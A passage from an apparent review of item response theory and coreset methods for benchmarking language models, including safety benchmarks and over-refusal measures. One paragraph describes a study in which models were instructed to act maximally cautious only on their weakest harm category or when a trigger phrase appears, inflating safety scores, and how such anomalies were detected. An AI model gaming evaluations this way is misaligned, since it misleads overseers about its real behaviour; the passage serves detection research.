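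Larger models tend to be better at many skills at once, but safety depends heavily on developers' training choices, so it is more likely to vary separately. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, fitted multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure, it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

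The table gives the correlations between some benchmark scores and the two dimensions. In Ai2's figures, safer models have lower values on the safety dimension. The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, so the table reverses the safety dimension to give safer models higher values.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
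| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ scores are almost unrelated to the safety dimension. To answer one BBQ question, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who is who and use the evidence in the text instead of an assumption about age. Ai2 concludes that a low BBQ score may reflect poor reasoning as well as prejudice. WMDP counts a failure to supply dangerous knowledge as the desired result, so weaker models look safer.

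The explanation for WMDP follows directly from its scoring. The one for BBQ is less certain, because developers of stronger models may also have trained them more carefully against stereotypes. Models that reason better would then score higher on BBQ even if the scores didn't depend on reasoning. To test this, one could train some models further against stereotypes while leaving their reasoning unchanged. If their BBQ scores rose sharply, the benchmark would measure more than reasoning.

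Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. A different set of models could do the same. If every developer gave its models the same safety training, the models would differ little in safety and the second dimension might disappear, even with the same items. The panel also contains no models released after March 2025.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden results, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark. This comparison doesn't show that two dimensions are better than one, because the simpler method also ignores how hard each item is. A one-dimensional IRT model would be a better comparison.

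HarmBench combines different behaviours. Ai2 found that HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were much less related to safety than its other requests. Stewart and colleagues found a similar division in 81 models from HELM Safety, a panel that included many closed models. They compared IRT models with one ability to a version with separate abilities for direct harmful requests, requests with added context, and requests for copyrighted text. The typical probability given to a hidden result was 72% for the best one-ability version and 77% for the three-ability version, a far larger gain than on MMLU.

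The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it. One way to check would be to ask the same models for equally well-known texts that are out of copyright. If the models that pass the copyright items can recite these texts, they are probably refusing to reproduce the protected ones rather than failing to remember them.

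Combining the three kinds of request can also make developers look different on single items. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall score, 13 items favoured one developer's models, but only one item did when they matched the models within each kind of request. They caution that the narrower matching may also hide real differences between the developers.

The scoring method can produce a dimension too. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They analyzed 134 of these models and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

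The first factor can clearly be interpreted as a model's tendency to refuse requests. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more do better on the first two and worse on the third, so averaging all three partly cancels out differences in how often models refuse.

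The other two factors are harder to interpret, because the benchmarks in each of the three factors were scored differently from those in the others. Language models scored the four benchmarks on the refusal factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which make up the contextual harm factor, were the only two scored by matching text against fixed phrases. The two truthfulness benchmarks were scored with a classifier and a measure of text similarity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could test whether the scoring shaped the factors by rescoring all the saved answers with the same judge. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench, which also tests refusals of harmful requests, the original scoring would explain at least part of the contextual harm factor.

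### What a shorter test leaves out

A coreset can rank the panel models correctly and still measure something narrower than the full benchmark. Suppose a test has 80 chemistry items and 20 law items, again with loadings of 0.7, and someone keeps the 20 items that correlate best with the total score.

| Correlation with the total score | General models | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry item | 0.70 | 0.68 |
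| Law item | 0.68 | 0.18 |

With the specialists, the short test would contain no law items. With the general models, the two kinds of item are almost tied, so the number of law items kept would depend on chance. Clustering based on the specialists' results would keep some law items, because those items form their own group. Clustering based on the general models' results would have little basis for separating the two subjects.

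Rare skills are especially easy to lose. Suppose 12 of 1,000 items require knowledge of Welsh, and only two of the 100 models in the panel have this knowledge. A method that forms 50 clusters might put these items in their own cluster, and one item would then represent the whole skill with a weight of 1.2%. Or it might group them with other items that hardly any model solves, and choose a non-Welsh item to represent the cluster. If the two models have average total scores, the Welsh items have almost no correlation with the total, and a filter that removes items with low discrimination would delete them.

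A random sample of 50 items would miss all 12 Welsh items about 54% of the time. Random sampling doesn't systematically favour common skills, but it can't guarantee that a rare one will be included. A tester who wants to test Welsh has to reserve places for Welsh items, whichever selection method they use.

Items that every panel model passes or fails are a more extreme case. Sharma and colleagues removed 85 of 513 HLE items because all 29 models missed them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed items without variation, correctly noting that they contain no information about differences within the panel. That is a good reason to leave such items out of an analysis of the panel, but a poor reason to leave them out of a test for future models.

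Suppose a safety benchmark has 400 requests, one of which asks for help with poisoning a town's water supply. All 81 panel models refuse that request, so the item's record is all ones, and dropping it does not reduce accuracy on the panel. But a new model might comply with this request and refuse all the others. It would score 399 out of 400 on the full benchmark, with the failure visible in the item-level results, and would get a perfect score on a short test that omits the item.

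If the 81 models were independent draws from a population, we could be 95% confident from their refusals that fewer than 3.6% of that population would comply. That limit may still be too high for a request this dangerous.

Many safety items are close to this situation. Three of the four refusal datasets that Stewart and colleagues considered had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so they analysed only HarmBench, where the rate was 67%. They add that the other three may still measure weaker models well. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports substantial ceiling effects in safety benchmarks.

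Easy items can also help identify a model that doesn't behave like the panel. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation, but only on their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. This could raise a model's score without making its normal behaviour safer. They looked for improbable patterns, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, they caught at least 80% of these cases. A test with only medium-difficulty items would provide less evidence for such a check.

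Ai2 reports that a test with 10% of the items in its 16 benchmarks generally preserved the models' order on reasoning and safety, as BenchMIRT defines those two dimensions. This result doesn't show whether the shorter test lost a skill that neither dimension represents. Ai2 also warns that someone could use its estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass.

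### Hard for models and hard for people

Words such as "reasoning" and "comprehension" come from the study of people, so it matters whether models and people find the same items hard. In 2019, Lalor and colleagues found only a moderate match, using networks much simpler than today's language models.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) made the comparison with newer models, using people's results on US national school tests and on reading questions for learners of English. For each item, it compared the share of people who answered correctly with the probability that a language model gave to the correct answer. The correlations were highest on a set of intermediate reading questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. At 0.56, a model's probabilities account for only about 31% of the variation in difficulty for people. Some models tended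 to be more confident on the items that people found harder.

These figures are for individual models, and a varied panel may match people better. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which groups of diverse models produced item parameters that correlated highly with those from human data. But *RIDE* (2025) found that difficulties estimated from 11 Qwen models correlated poorly with human ratings of mathematics problems. The poor correlation could be due to the small number of models or to their shared family, and ratings are also a different measure from people's actual results.

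The strongest models may not be the best guide to how difficult people find a question. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had language models play students of different abilities and fitted IRT models to their answers. Language models that were weaker at mathematics often imitated struggling students better, apparently because strong models have trouble reproducing realistic mistakes. A panel chosen to predict the next frontier model's performance could therefore predict poorly which questions students will find hard.

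If different items are hard for people and for models, a model's high score is weaker evidence that it has the same ability as a person with that score. The difference doesn't invalidate the benchmark for comparing models. Even close agreement wouldn't prove that the abilities are the same, since people and models could find the same items hard for different reasons.

### Claims about the panel itself

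Researchers can avoid many of these problems by limiting their claims to the panel they studied. Stewart and colleagues do this by describing their results as properties of the datasets as evaluated with these 81 models, not of the benchmarks in general. The difficulty of a human test also depends on who takes it, but the test is still useful for comparing people from the same population.

For such limited claims, it may not matter whether two skills are really one. In the panel of general models, chemistry and law abilities have a correlation of 0.95. Predicting a model's law ability from its chemistry ability gives a typical error of 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 1 when nothing is known about the model. That may be accurate enough to choose among those models with a single score. In the panel of specialists, knowing a model's chemistry ability leaves the error at 1, so a buyer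 who needs a model for legal work has to test it on law.

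## Describing items without a panel's results

A new benchmark has no response matrix, so nobody can yet represent its items by which models solve them, but their text is already available. The text can also distinguish items with identical records. In the toy table, q6 and q7 have the same record, but one is about chemistry and the other about law.

### Rating what an item demands

Scales++, the method of Bean and colleagues, describes each item with 16 ratings of the abilities and knowledge it requires. The rating scales come from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people think. The other five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday life.

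Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high) and has three examples for every level. On the attention scale, a question about who wrote the boxing rules of 1867 is at level 2 if it has four answer options, and at level 3 if it has eight options and a sentence of background.

The method has six steps:

1. For each item and each scale, give GPT-4o the item and the description of the scale. GPT-4o reasons step by step and then gives a whole number from 0 to 5. This takes 16 calls per item.
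2. Drop any scale on which all items have the same rating. Compress the remaining ratings to three numbers per item with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Group the items with K-means clustering, and choose the item closest to the centre of each group.
4. Run the target model on the chosen items. The share it gets right, weighted by the size of the groups, is one estimate of its full score.
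5. For each scale, fit a curve that predicts the target's chance of success from an item's rating. Artificial failures at a rating of 20 make the curve fall as the demand rises. Averaging the 16 curves gives a prediction for each remaining item, and these predictions provide another estimate of the full score.
6. Combine the two estimates.

The weights in step 6 follow the same rule as in gp-IRT, but use the estimated bias of the curves instead of the typical error of the IRT predictions.

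Averaging the curves in step 5 can hide a decisive weakness. Suppose a law item has a rating of 5 for applied sciences, the scale that includes law, and 0 for everything else. If the target knows no law, the applied-sciences curve might predict a 10% chance of success while the other 15 curves each predict 80%. The average is 76%, although the target will very likely miss the item. Zhou and colleagues use a different rule when they explain the scales, in which one insufficient ability is enough to predict failure.

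### Accuracy and cost

Bean and colleagues tested Scales++ on the 28,659 items of the Open LLM Leaderboard, drawn from six benchmarks. They used the 95 newest of 395 models as targets and the other 300 as the panel for gp-IRT. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. Scales++ Lite replaces GPT-4o with a small network that predicts the ratings from a language model's internal representation of the text.

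| Share of items | Random items | gp-IRT | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Scales++ had the lowest error with 0.25% of the items (about 72), but random selection was slightly better at 0.5% and equally good at 2%. When Bean and colleagues treated the six benchmarks separately and kept 2% of each, random selection did at least as well as Scales++ on five of them.

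The comparison with gp-IRT may also be too favourable to Scales++. Maia Polo and colleagues reported an error of 1.9 points for gp-IRT with 100 MMLU items and the newest models as targets. Bean and colleagues' version had an error of 2.9 points with about 140 items.

Bean and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had no public item-level results to build a panel from. With 2% of the items, about 50, the error was 2.9 points for Scales++ and 3.2 for random items. The standard errors were 0.3 and 0.4, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Scales++ had a clearer advantage with 1% of the items, with an error of 3.5 points compared with 5.3 for random items.

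They also released a short version of the exam with the items that gave the best predictions. Because these items were chosen by how well they predict these six models' scores, the selection again depends on a small panel, and the error could be larger for a seventh model.

Bean and colleagues calculate that selecting items with Scales++ takes less than one eighteenth as many calls as with IRT, because rating an item takes 16 calls and running a panel of 300 models on it takes 300. The ratio depends on the size of the panel. Bowyer and colleagues used 30 models, which takes only about twice as many calls as Scales++, and RepCore used ten, which takes fewer. The calculation also counts every call equally, but reasoning through a long rubric probably takes more computation than answering a multiple-choice question. Rating the leaderboard's items took a week. Scales++ Lite needed less than 20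 minutes for the same items, after training on 8,000 other texts that GPT-4o had rated.

### Does the description depend only on the item?

Bean and colleagues argue that they select items by their intrinsic properties, not by the failures of particular models. This is true in one useful sense, because the ratings stay the same when new models appear. Items q4 and q5, the two yes-or-no questions that test the same skill, would probably get similar ratings even though their response records are opposites.

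But the ratings still come from a model. To check GPT-4o's judgement, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of items and agree on a level for each. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 across the scales, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94. This is good agreement, though GPT-4o could still misrate particular kinds of item. One could check Scales++ directly by repeating the ratings with a different model and seeing whether the items keep the same neighbours.

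The choice of scales also limits which differences between items the ratings can show. Law and medicine both count as applied sciences, so a legal item and a medical item can have identical ratings even if different models solve them. No scale is specific to Welsh, so a Welsh item could have ratings close to those of items in other languages. Only 52% of the GSM8K items had a unique set of ratings, compared with at least 84% on each of the other five benchmarks. A wrong answer key doesn't affect an item's ratings, because the rating prompt includes the question but not the key.

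Scales++ leaves out three scales that Zhou and colleagues included: how unusual a task is, how long it takes, and how hard it is to guess the answer. An open question and its multiple-choice version could therefore get nearly the same ratings, even though a model can answer the second by luck.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes that Zhou and colleagues' collection has no questions above level 5, which weakens estimates for the most capable models. It adds that the questions are text-only and that no scale covers agentic work, such as repairing software with tools.

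The ratings help predict which items a model will solve. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and trained a predictor for each of 15 models on that model's own results. They measured how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it missed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Predictor uses | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
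| Ratings | 84% | 75% |
| A language model trained on the question text | 84% | 69% |
| Averages of word embeddings | 81% | 48% |

The predictor that used the ratings also used the guessing scale. Each predictor learned from thousands of results, whereas a coreset of 72 items provides far less information about the target. Still, the ratings transferred to new benchmarks better than the other descriptions of the text.

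### How much the wording reveals

An item's difficulty is easier to predict than its whole response record. Paquin and Jain tried to predict difficulty on MMLU, using difficulties estimated from their 1,000 models. A small text encoder, which converts a question and its options into a list of numbers, explained about 13% of the variation in difficulty on items held out of the fit. Nine measures of complexity, such as sentence structure and word rarity, explained 3%, and word count explained less than 1%.

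An item's subject alone, one of 57, explained 13.5%, slightly more than the encoder did. Much of what the encoder detected may therefore have been the subject.

Paquin and Jain treat the encoder's result as an estimate of the most that any method could learn from the text. Their figures contradict this. The encoder and the subject label together explained 16%, more than the encoder alone, and the subject is usually obvious from the question, so a better encoder might find more.

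Results on other benchmarks vary widely. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) estimated question difficulty from the results of up to 5,000 models. They had a language model compare easy and hard questions and propose plain-language reasons for the difference, such as "the solver must set up and solve an algebraic equation". Another language model judged which questions each reason applied to, and a regression predicted difficulty from these judgements.

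The reasons explained 58% of the variation in difficulty on six tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, 37% on GSM8K and 9% on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. A text model trained directly on the difficulties explained 65% on BIG-Bench Hard, 36% on GSM8K and none on WinoGrande. Combining the two raised the GSM8K figure to 47%. The high figures for BIG-Bench Hard may come partly from recognising the task, since some of the tasks differ mainly in whether a model has to order three, five or seven objects.

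People predicted WinoGrande difficulty much better than these methods. When they compared two questions, they picked the one with the higher estimated difficulty 73% of the time. Cui and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to explaining about 45% of the variation in difficulty. The wording therefore contains information that the automatic methods missed.

Cui and colleagues also edited questions to test whether the reasons they proposed affect difficulty. One edit added a fourth kind of clothing to a shopping problem that had three. Across 17 models, edits meant to make GSM8K questions harder lowered average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make others easier raised it from 26% to 58%. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation that the reasons affect difficulty. Comparing these edits with ones that reword a question without changing the relevant feature would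 show how much of the effect comes from rewriting alone.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that wording has also been of limited use in predicting which medical exam questions people find hard. It proposes having language models judge or answer the questions. Having several models answer them would again require a panel's results.

Even a perfect prediction of difficulty would leave much of the response record unknown. For example, it couldn't distinguish q3, q4 and q5 in the toy table.

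### Learning positions from text and results

JE-IRT, the method of Yao and colleagues whose clusters only partly matched MMLU's subjects, uses a panel's results to learn which features of the text matter. Its inputs are the questions from ten benchmarks and the right or wrong results of 112 language models. It has three steps:

1. Convert each question into numbers with an existing text encoder, then use a small trainable network to turn these into the question's embedding.
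2. Give each language model an embedding of the same length.
3. Adjust the network and the language models' embeddings until they predict the observed results as well as possible.

The formula for the prediction is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m·u − L)))

Here m is the language model's embedding, and u and L are the direction and length of the question's embedding vector. The direction is meant to represent the question's topic, and the length its difficulty.

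Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and a language model is at (3, 1). For a chemistry question with direction (1, 0) and length 2, m·u − L is 3 − 2 = 1, so the chance of success is 73%. For a law question with direction (0, 1) and the same length, m·u − L is 1 − 2 = −1, so the chance is 27%. The chance is also 27% for a chemistry question with length 4, because its greater difficulty outweighs the language model's strength in chemistry.

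This could help with q6 and q7. If the panel had solved some easier chemistry and law questions, the network could learn to give the two subjects different directions and then separate q6 from q7 by their wording.

JE-IRT correctly predicted about 75% of the results on new questions from familiar benchmarks. Adding a new language model requires fitting only its embedding. Doing this with a tenth of the usual training data gave an accuracy within half a percentage point of that of full training with all the models.

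JE-IRT predicted less accurately which models would answer a question correctly when the question came from a new benchmark. Yao and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time during training, and average accuracy fell to 63%. Accuracy hardly changed on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, but on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, it fell from 80% to 27%, which is worse than random guessing. JE-IRT can give coordinates to an item that no model has attempted, but those coordinates may be badly misleading if the item is unlike the training questions.

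### Skills drafted from text and revised by results

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, describe items by a list of required skills. Cognitive diagnosis is a branch of psychometrics that estimates which skills a test taker has or lacks. The method starts from the text of each question and its reference solution, and from a panel's right or wrong results:

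1. Convert the question and solution into numbers with a text encoder, and group similar items.
2. Have a language model name the skill that the items in each group share. This produces a draft table with one required skill per item.
3. Fit the results, estimating which skills each panel model has and changing the draft where the results contradict it.

In the formula in step 3, a model that has every skill an item requires solves the item with probability c, and a model that lacks one or more of those skills solves it with probability g. This formula can describe a question that requires both chemistry and law, which an IRT formula that adds up abilities can't.

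Liu and colleagues applied the method to the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and got 28 skills. For a question about the smallest distance between a parabola and the origin, the draft listed only the range of functions as a required skill. Revising the draft using the results added solving equations. For a question about two quadratic equations with a common root, the draft listed complex numbers. The revision replaced this with solving equations and the range of functions, which fits the solution better.

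The text had little influence on this fit. The method initially gave each entry in the draft a 90% chance of being right, which favored keeping the entry by ln 9 = 2.2 units of log-probability. With 2,765 models in the panel, a change could overcome that advantage by improving the fit by an average of only 0.0008 units per model. The skill names come from the draft, so they may no longer describe the skills accurately after many entries change.

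Text should matter more when the panel is small. In simulations with 1,000 items, 30 skills and a draft with about 5% of its entries wrong, Liu and colleagues varied how much weight the method gave the draft. With 500 models, giving it more weight raised the share of items with exactly the right skills from 86% to 97%. With 3,000 models, the method found the right skills for practically all items either way.

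The fitted skills leave much of the success on MATH unexplained. On average, a model with all the required skills solved an item 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a model that lacked one. Liu and colleagues had also removed items and models with less than 5% correct answers. This reduced the benchmark from 1,324 items to 903, so the analysis leaves out the hardest third.

### Choosing a description

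The table compares the three approaches. RepCore's hidden-state embeddings are also a hybrid, since they combine a model's internal representation of an item with whether the model answered it correctly.

| | Panel results | Content ratings | Text and results together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | tinyBenchmarks | Scales++ | JE-IRT, cognitive diagnosis |
| Needs | A panel's results on every item | Item text, rating scales and a rating model | Item text and a panel's results |
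| Can reveal | Which items the same models solve, and possible faults in answer keys | Differences in content, even between items that no model solves | Which features of the text go with success or failure |
| How it fails | Reflects copies and habits in the panel, and can't separate items with identical records | Misses anything outside the scales, and wrong answer keys | Can carry over the panel's biases, and may fail on unfamiliar items |
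| Works for a new benchmark | Only after a panel has attempted it | Yes | JE-IRT does, with lower accuracy; cognitive diagnosis gives only a draft |

A tester can use content ratings to group items without trusting the ratings to predict scores. In the earlier example of 300 items that no panel model solved, suppose the ratings divide the items into 200 on chemistry and 100 on law. The tester picks ten chemistry items and five law items at random. If the target solves every chemistry item and no law item, these 15 results give the correct total of 200. Picking 15 items at random from all 300 would give an estimate with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, or 36 items.

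Real groups are less uniform, so the gain would usually be smaller. But as with AIPW, a poor description doesn't systematically make the estimate too high or too low.
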